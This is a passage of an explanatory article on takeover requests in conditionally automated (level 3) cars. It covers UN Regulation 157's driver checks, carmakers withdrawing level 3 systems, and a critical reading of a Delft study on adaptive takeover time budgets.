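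For unplanned events there is no minimum, and the driver gets whatever time remains when the car detects the problem. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary obstacle from any speed at which the automation operates. So the regulation fixes how long the car waits for an unresponsive driver, while the time budget depends on what is ahead. The regulation also requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition but gives no figure.

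### Checking that the driver is available

The regulation also requires the car to monitor its driver, but it does not require a forecast. The car must send a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The United Nations text gives blinking, eye closure, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the driving controls as examples. Manufacturers choose the signs and justify them to the organisation that tests the car for approval, so two approved cars may check for different signs.

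If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car has to send a takeover request. If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after giving the last sign of being available, the car could start its warning after 30 seconds, send the request after 45, begin to brake after 55 and stop after 64, more than two kilometres down the road. Manufacturers may make the car react much sooner, and the automation keeps driving throughout, so the delay matters only if it reaches a limit in the meantime.

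These checks can detect a driver who is asleep or absent. A driver absorbed in Tetris still blinks and moves their head, so they would probably pass. But in the two Aachen glance studies, nearly two-thirds of the drivers playing Tetris failed to take over safely.

The check at the handover is stricter. When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the automation may switch off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or turning the head mainly towards the driving task. Drivers can still bypass this check by overriding the automation, although the force they need on the wheel may depend on how attentive they seem.

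These conditions resemble the first two steps of the Aachen pattern, gaze and grip. Under the regulation, they determine whether the automation may release control, while the researchers want to predict a failed takeover from their absence. A car approved under Regulation 157 probably already has many of the sensors needed for a diagnostic takeover request.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Hardly anyone can currently buy a car to which these rules apply. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, only BMW and Mercedes offered level 3 in Germany, and both have removed it from their revised models. Dnistran reported in January that Mercedes's Drive Pilot had also been the only such system in private cars in the United States (*The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*).

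China has approved two models, the Changan Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S, according to *我国L3级自动驾驶准入车型有哪些？* (汽车视点, 2026). Neither seems to be on sale to individuals. Designated companies operate them on set routes, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing, and the public can hail rides in them. These details come from *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026), which was generated from social media posts, so they are less certain than the rest.

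The manufacturers blame the market more than the technology. BMW charged €6,000 for its system, and its development chief told BMWBLOG and other media that demand was too low to make a profit. Mercedes told WardsAuto that its reasons were the limited value to customers and the difficulty of getting approval state by state in the US. Its American customers had paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

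Stellantis paused its AutoDrive Level 3 programme in 2025, before it reached customers. S&P Global's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand* also mentions technical challenges. A later S&P Global analysis (2026) includes a complaint directly relevant to handovers, that one of the early systems, priced at €6,000 to €7,000, regularly switched itself off.

Reports differ on whether Mercedes will return to level 3. WardsAuto described plans for a version that works at up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In November, the company's technology chief said it would skip level 3 and go to level 4, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article from the same month in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes Mercedes and BMW as leaving level 3 only for the time being.

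Other manufacturers are still working towards it. Changan expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026). *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that General Motors plans to launch an eyes-off Cadillac in 2028, and that several competitors have the same target year for systems that work at highway speeds. GM is testing volunteers in a simulator that records their eye movements, heart activity and sweating, signals that researchers have used to predict takeovers.

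At those speeds, the time budget will matter more than it did in the first level 3 cars. A car in a traffic jam at 60 km/h can stop within 35 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², so a driver who doesn't respond is a fairly small problem. At 130 km/h, stopping at the same braking rate takes 163 metres.

For now, Mercedes and BMW are replacing level 3 with more capable level 2 systems, which give the driver no time budget. The UN's newer Regulation 171 covers such driver-assistance systems and keeps the driver responsible for controlling the car. Under the regulation, only automated driving systems may let a driver disengage from driving.

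### The Delft experiment

The alternative is to calculate a separate time budget for each takeover, using the Delft formula mentioned earlier:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues used their simulator experiment with 57 drivers to find out how long the buffer should be. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway with a crash ahead, and the drivers always had a time budget of seven seconds.

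Each driver took over nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. In the task, drivers watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when its position matched the one a set number of steps earlier. After each takeover, they rated their performance and the risk they had felt, and used a slider to show how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

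Nobody crashed, so seven seconds was enough for basic safety in this scene, but it suited some conditions better than others. In denser traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision, felt more at risk and wanted more time. The memory task had a weaker effect. It brought drivers closer to a collision and made them less satisfied and more worried, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, or how much time they wanted.

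Giving drivers more time to take over may not offset the effect of dense traffic. In a study by Jin and colleagues that the Delft researchers cite, denser traffic made drivers control the car more abruptly whether they had seven seconds or ten.

### Why five to six seconds came out best

Drivers with a takeover buffer of five to six seconds were the most satisfied, reported almost no risk and braked most gently. Steering and the shortest time to collision were about equally good with buffers of four, five and six seconds.

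Liang and colleagues also divided the buffer into the time drivers spent on the manoeuvre and the time left afterwards. Drivers who finished the manoeuvre in under a second tended to rush or overreact, so the researchers recommend allowing at least one second for it. Among the other drivers, those who took longer drove more abruptly and felt worse about it. The time left afterwards made little difference, except that drivers with four seconds left had braked less sharply.

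However, every driver had seven seconds, so the buffer was the time left after the driver took over, not an amount the researchers assigned. Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds had taken over within one or two. They may have done well because they were skilled or the road was empty. The experiment shows that quick takeovers went well, but it doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well with the same buffer.

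The experiment also could not show whether eight seconds would be better than six, because the longest possible buffer was seven. The levelling off at five to six seconds occurs near the upper limit of the buffers tested, though Liang and colleagues describe it as a sign that further time adds little. On average, drivers at every buffer length still wanted more time. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which the Delft team also cites, people could choose between three, four, five and six seconds. They liked four best, and all of those takeovers succeeded.

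The proposed rule is therefore based on the buffer drivers said they wanted. Those who had taken over within about two seconds wanted a median of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30. Liang and colleagues add 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

They compared this rule with the fixed seven seconds by checking which came closer to the time budget each driver had wanted. The rule's average error was 13 per cent smaller, and a measure that gives large errors more weight fell by 16 per cent. The gain is modest, and the test favoured the rule because the two buffer lengths came from the same drivers, who had already shown that they found seven seconds too short. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have matched their wishes about as well, but the comparison did not include one.

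Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no driver experienced an adaptive budget either. They measured how well a formula fits people's preferences and did not test whether anyone would drive more safely with it.

### A quick driver and a slow driver

Suppose the motorway car has information about an obstacle early enough to choose when to send its request. It predicts that one driver will take two seconds to start driving and another five. The table compares the Delft rule with two fixed budgets at 130 km/h, assuming both predictions are right.

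| | Quick driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted takeover time | 2.00 s | 5.00 s |
| Takeover buffer added by the rule | 6.35 s | 5.30 s |
| Resulting time budget | 8.35 s | 10.30 s |
| Distance to the obstacle at the request | 302 m | 372 m |
| Buffer with a fixed 7 s | 5.00 s | 2.00 s |
| Buffer with a fixed 10 s | 8.00 s | 5.00 s |

Compared with a fixed seven seconds, a predicted time budget helps the slow driver most. With seven seconds, the car has to start braking to a stop at 5 m/s² after 3.4 seconds, while the driver is still getting ready. With the predicted 10.3 seconds, it can wait until 6.7 seconds, when the driver has been driving for 1.7 seconds. But a fixed ten seconds helps the slow driver nearly as much, without any prediction.

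The rule also has an odd drop in the middle. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40, despite being predicted to be slower. The budget doesn't return to 9.35 seconds until the prediction reaches 4.05. A smooth formula would avoid this. Liang and colleagues fitted one to the drivers' preferences (preferred budget = 6.14 seconds + 0.86 × takeover time) but did not use it for the rule.

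### When the prediction is wrong

Any error in the predicted takeover time makes the time budget wrong by the same amount. If the car uses the quick driver's predicted time for the slow driver, it allows 8.35 seconds, which leaves the slow driver 3.35 seconds for the manoeuvre. That is more than a fixed budget of seven seconds would leave, but less than a fixed budget of ten.

The buffer is long enough to cover most errors of this kind. With the 5.30-second buffer, a driver would have less than one second left only if they were more than 4.3 seconds slower than predicted. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, roughly the typical error of the Delft prediction model, this would happen about once in 2,000 takeovers. The true rate is probably higher, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest.

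A bigger difficulty is that driver characteristics barely improved the Delft model's predictions. A car using such a model would give almost every driver the same time budget, which is little different from a fixed one.

Giving a driver too little time is also worse than giving too much. A quick driver who gets ten seconds instead of 8.35 loses less than two seconds of a game, but a slow driver who gets too little time may crash. Until predictions improve a great deal, this favours a generous fixed time budget wherever the car can detect in advance that it will reach its limit.

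For planned events, Regulation 157 already requires a minimum of 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h, which is longer than the Delft rule would give either driver in the example. Under that rule, only a driver with a predicted takeover time of more than 9.2 seconds would need longer. For unplanned events, the car must send its request as soon as it detects the problem, so it can't delay the request for a quick driver. Under the current rules, a prediction could therefore lengthen the time budget but hardly ever shorten it.

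### Requests that come too early

The main argument against a generous time budget for everyone is that drivers may not take a very early request seriously. Drawing on earlier studies, Liang (2026) warns in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* that such a request can seem like a false alarm, particularly if the driver cannot yet see the reason for it. A driver who looks up, sees an empty road and returns to the tablet may be less ready than one who got the request later. The Delft experiment could not test whether this happens, because every request came seven seconds ahead.

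Splitting the request into a two-stage warning might prevent this. The first signal is a cue to get ready, and the second is a cue to act. Because the first requires no immediate action, an empty road need not make it seem false. The escalation in Regulation 157 is different because both stages make the same demand, and the second is only harder to ignore.

Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues in which drivers' satisfaction first rose and then fell as the interval between the two signals grew. Seven seconds gave drivers enough time to understand the situation, and they drove well and were satisfied. With nine seconds, they paid more attention to their non-driving task, presumably because they felt they could finish something first. The two-second difference suggests that a preparatory warning loses its effect quickly.

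This supports an interval of about seven seconds between the signals, but it doesn't show that two signals are better than one early request. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same total time and vary only the number of signals. The Aachen comparison did not do this either.

Two signals also require a long stretch of road. If the second came seven seconds before the limit and the first seven seconds before that, the system would need 14 seconds' notice of the limit, or 506 metres at 130 km/h. That is very close to the minimum for planned events under Regulation 157, so a manufacturer could fit both signals into the time the rule already requires. The first signal would have to count as the takeover request, however, because the ten-second wait starts there.

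A two-stage warning also makes the prediction less important. A slow driver can put the tablet away and find their shoes after the first signal, while a quick driver can wait for the second, so the car doesn't have to distinguish between them.

### When there is no time to allot

An adaptive time budget works only if the car can choose when to send its request. Liang restricts the method to limits that the car detects well in advance, such as the end of a motorway, roadworks or severe weather, and leaves sudden emergencies to automatic braking and minimum risk manoeuvres. Regulation 157, however, treats roadworks and bad weather as unplanned events, which the car may not discover until it is close.

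If a sensor fails without warning, a prediction can't give the car more time, but knowing that the driver needs five seconds might help the car decide what to do until the driver takes over. After a severe failure, the ten-second wait doesn't apply, though the car must still try to make a safe handover possible.

The broken-down vehicle lies between these cases. In the earlier example, the car detected it eight seconds ahead, or 289 metres away, so without slowing down it could not give the slow driver the 10.3 seconds that the Delft rule prescribes. Braking gently at 1.6 m/s² from the moment of the request would stretch the eight seconds to about 10.3.

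If the slow driver then took over after five seconds, the car would be travelling at 102 km/h with 128 metres to go. The driver would have 4.5 seconds to change lanes at that speed, instead of three seconds at 130 km/h. Regulation 157 already lets the car slow down while it waits for the driver.
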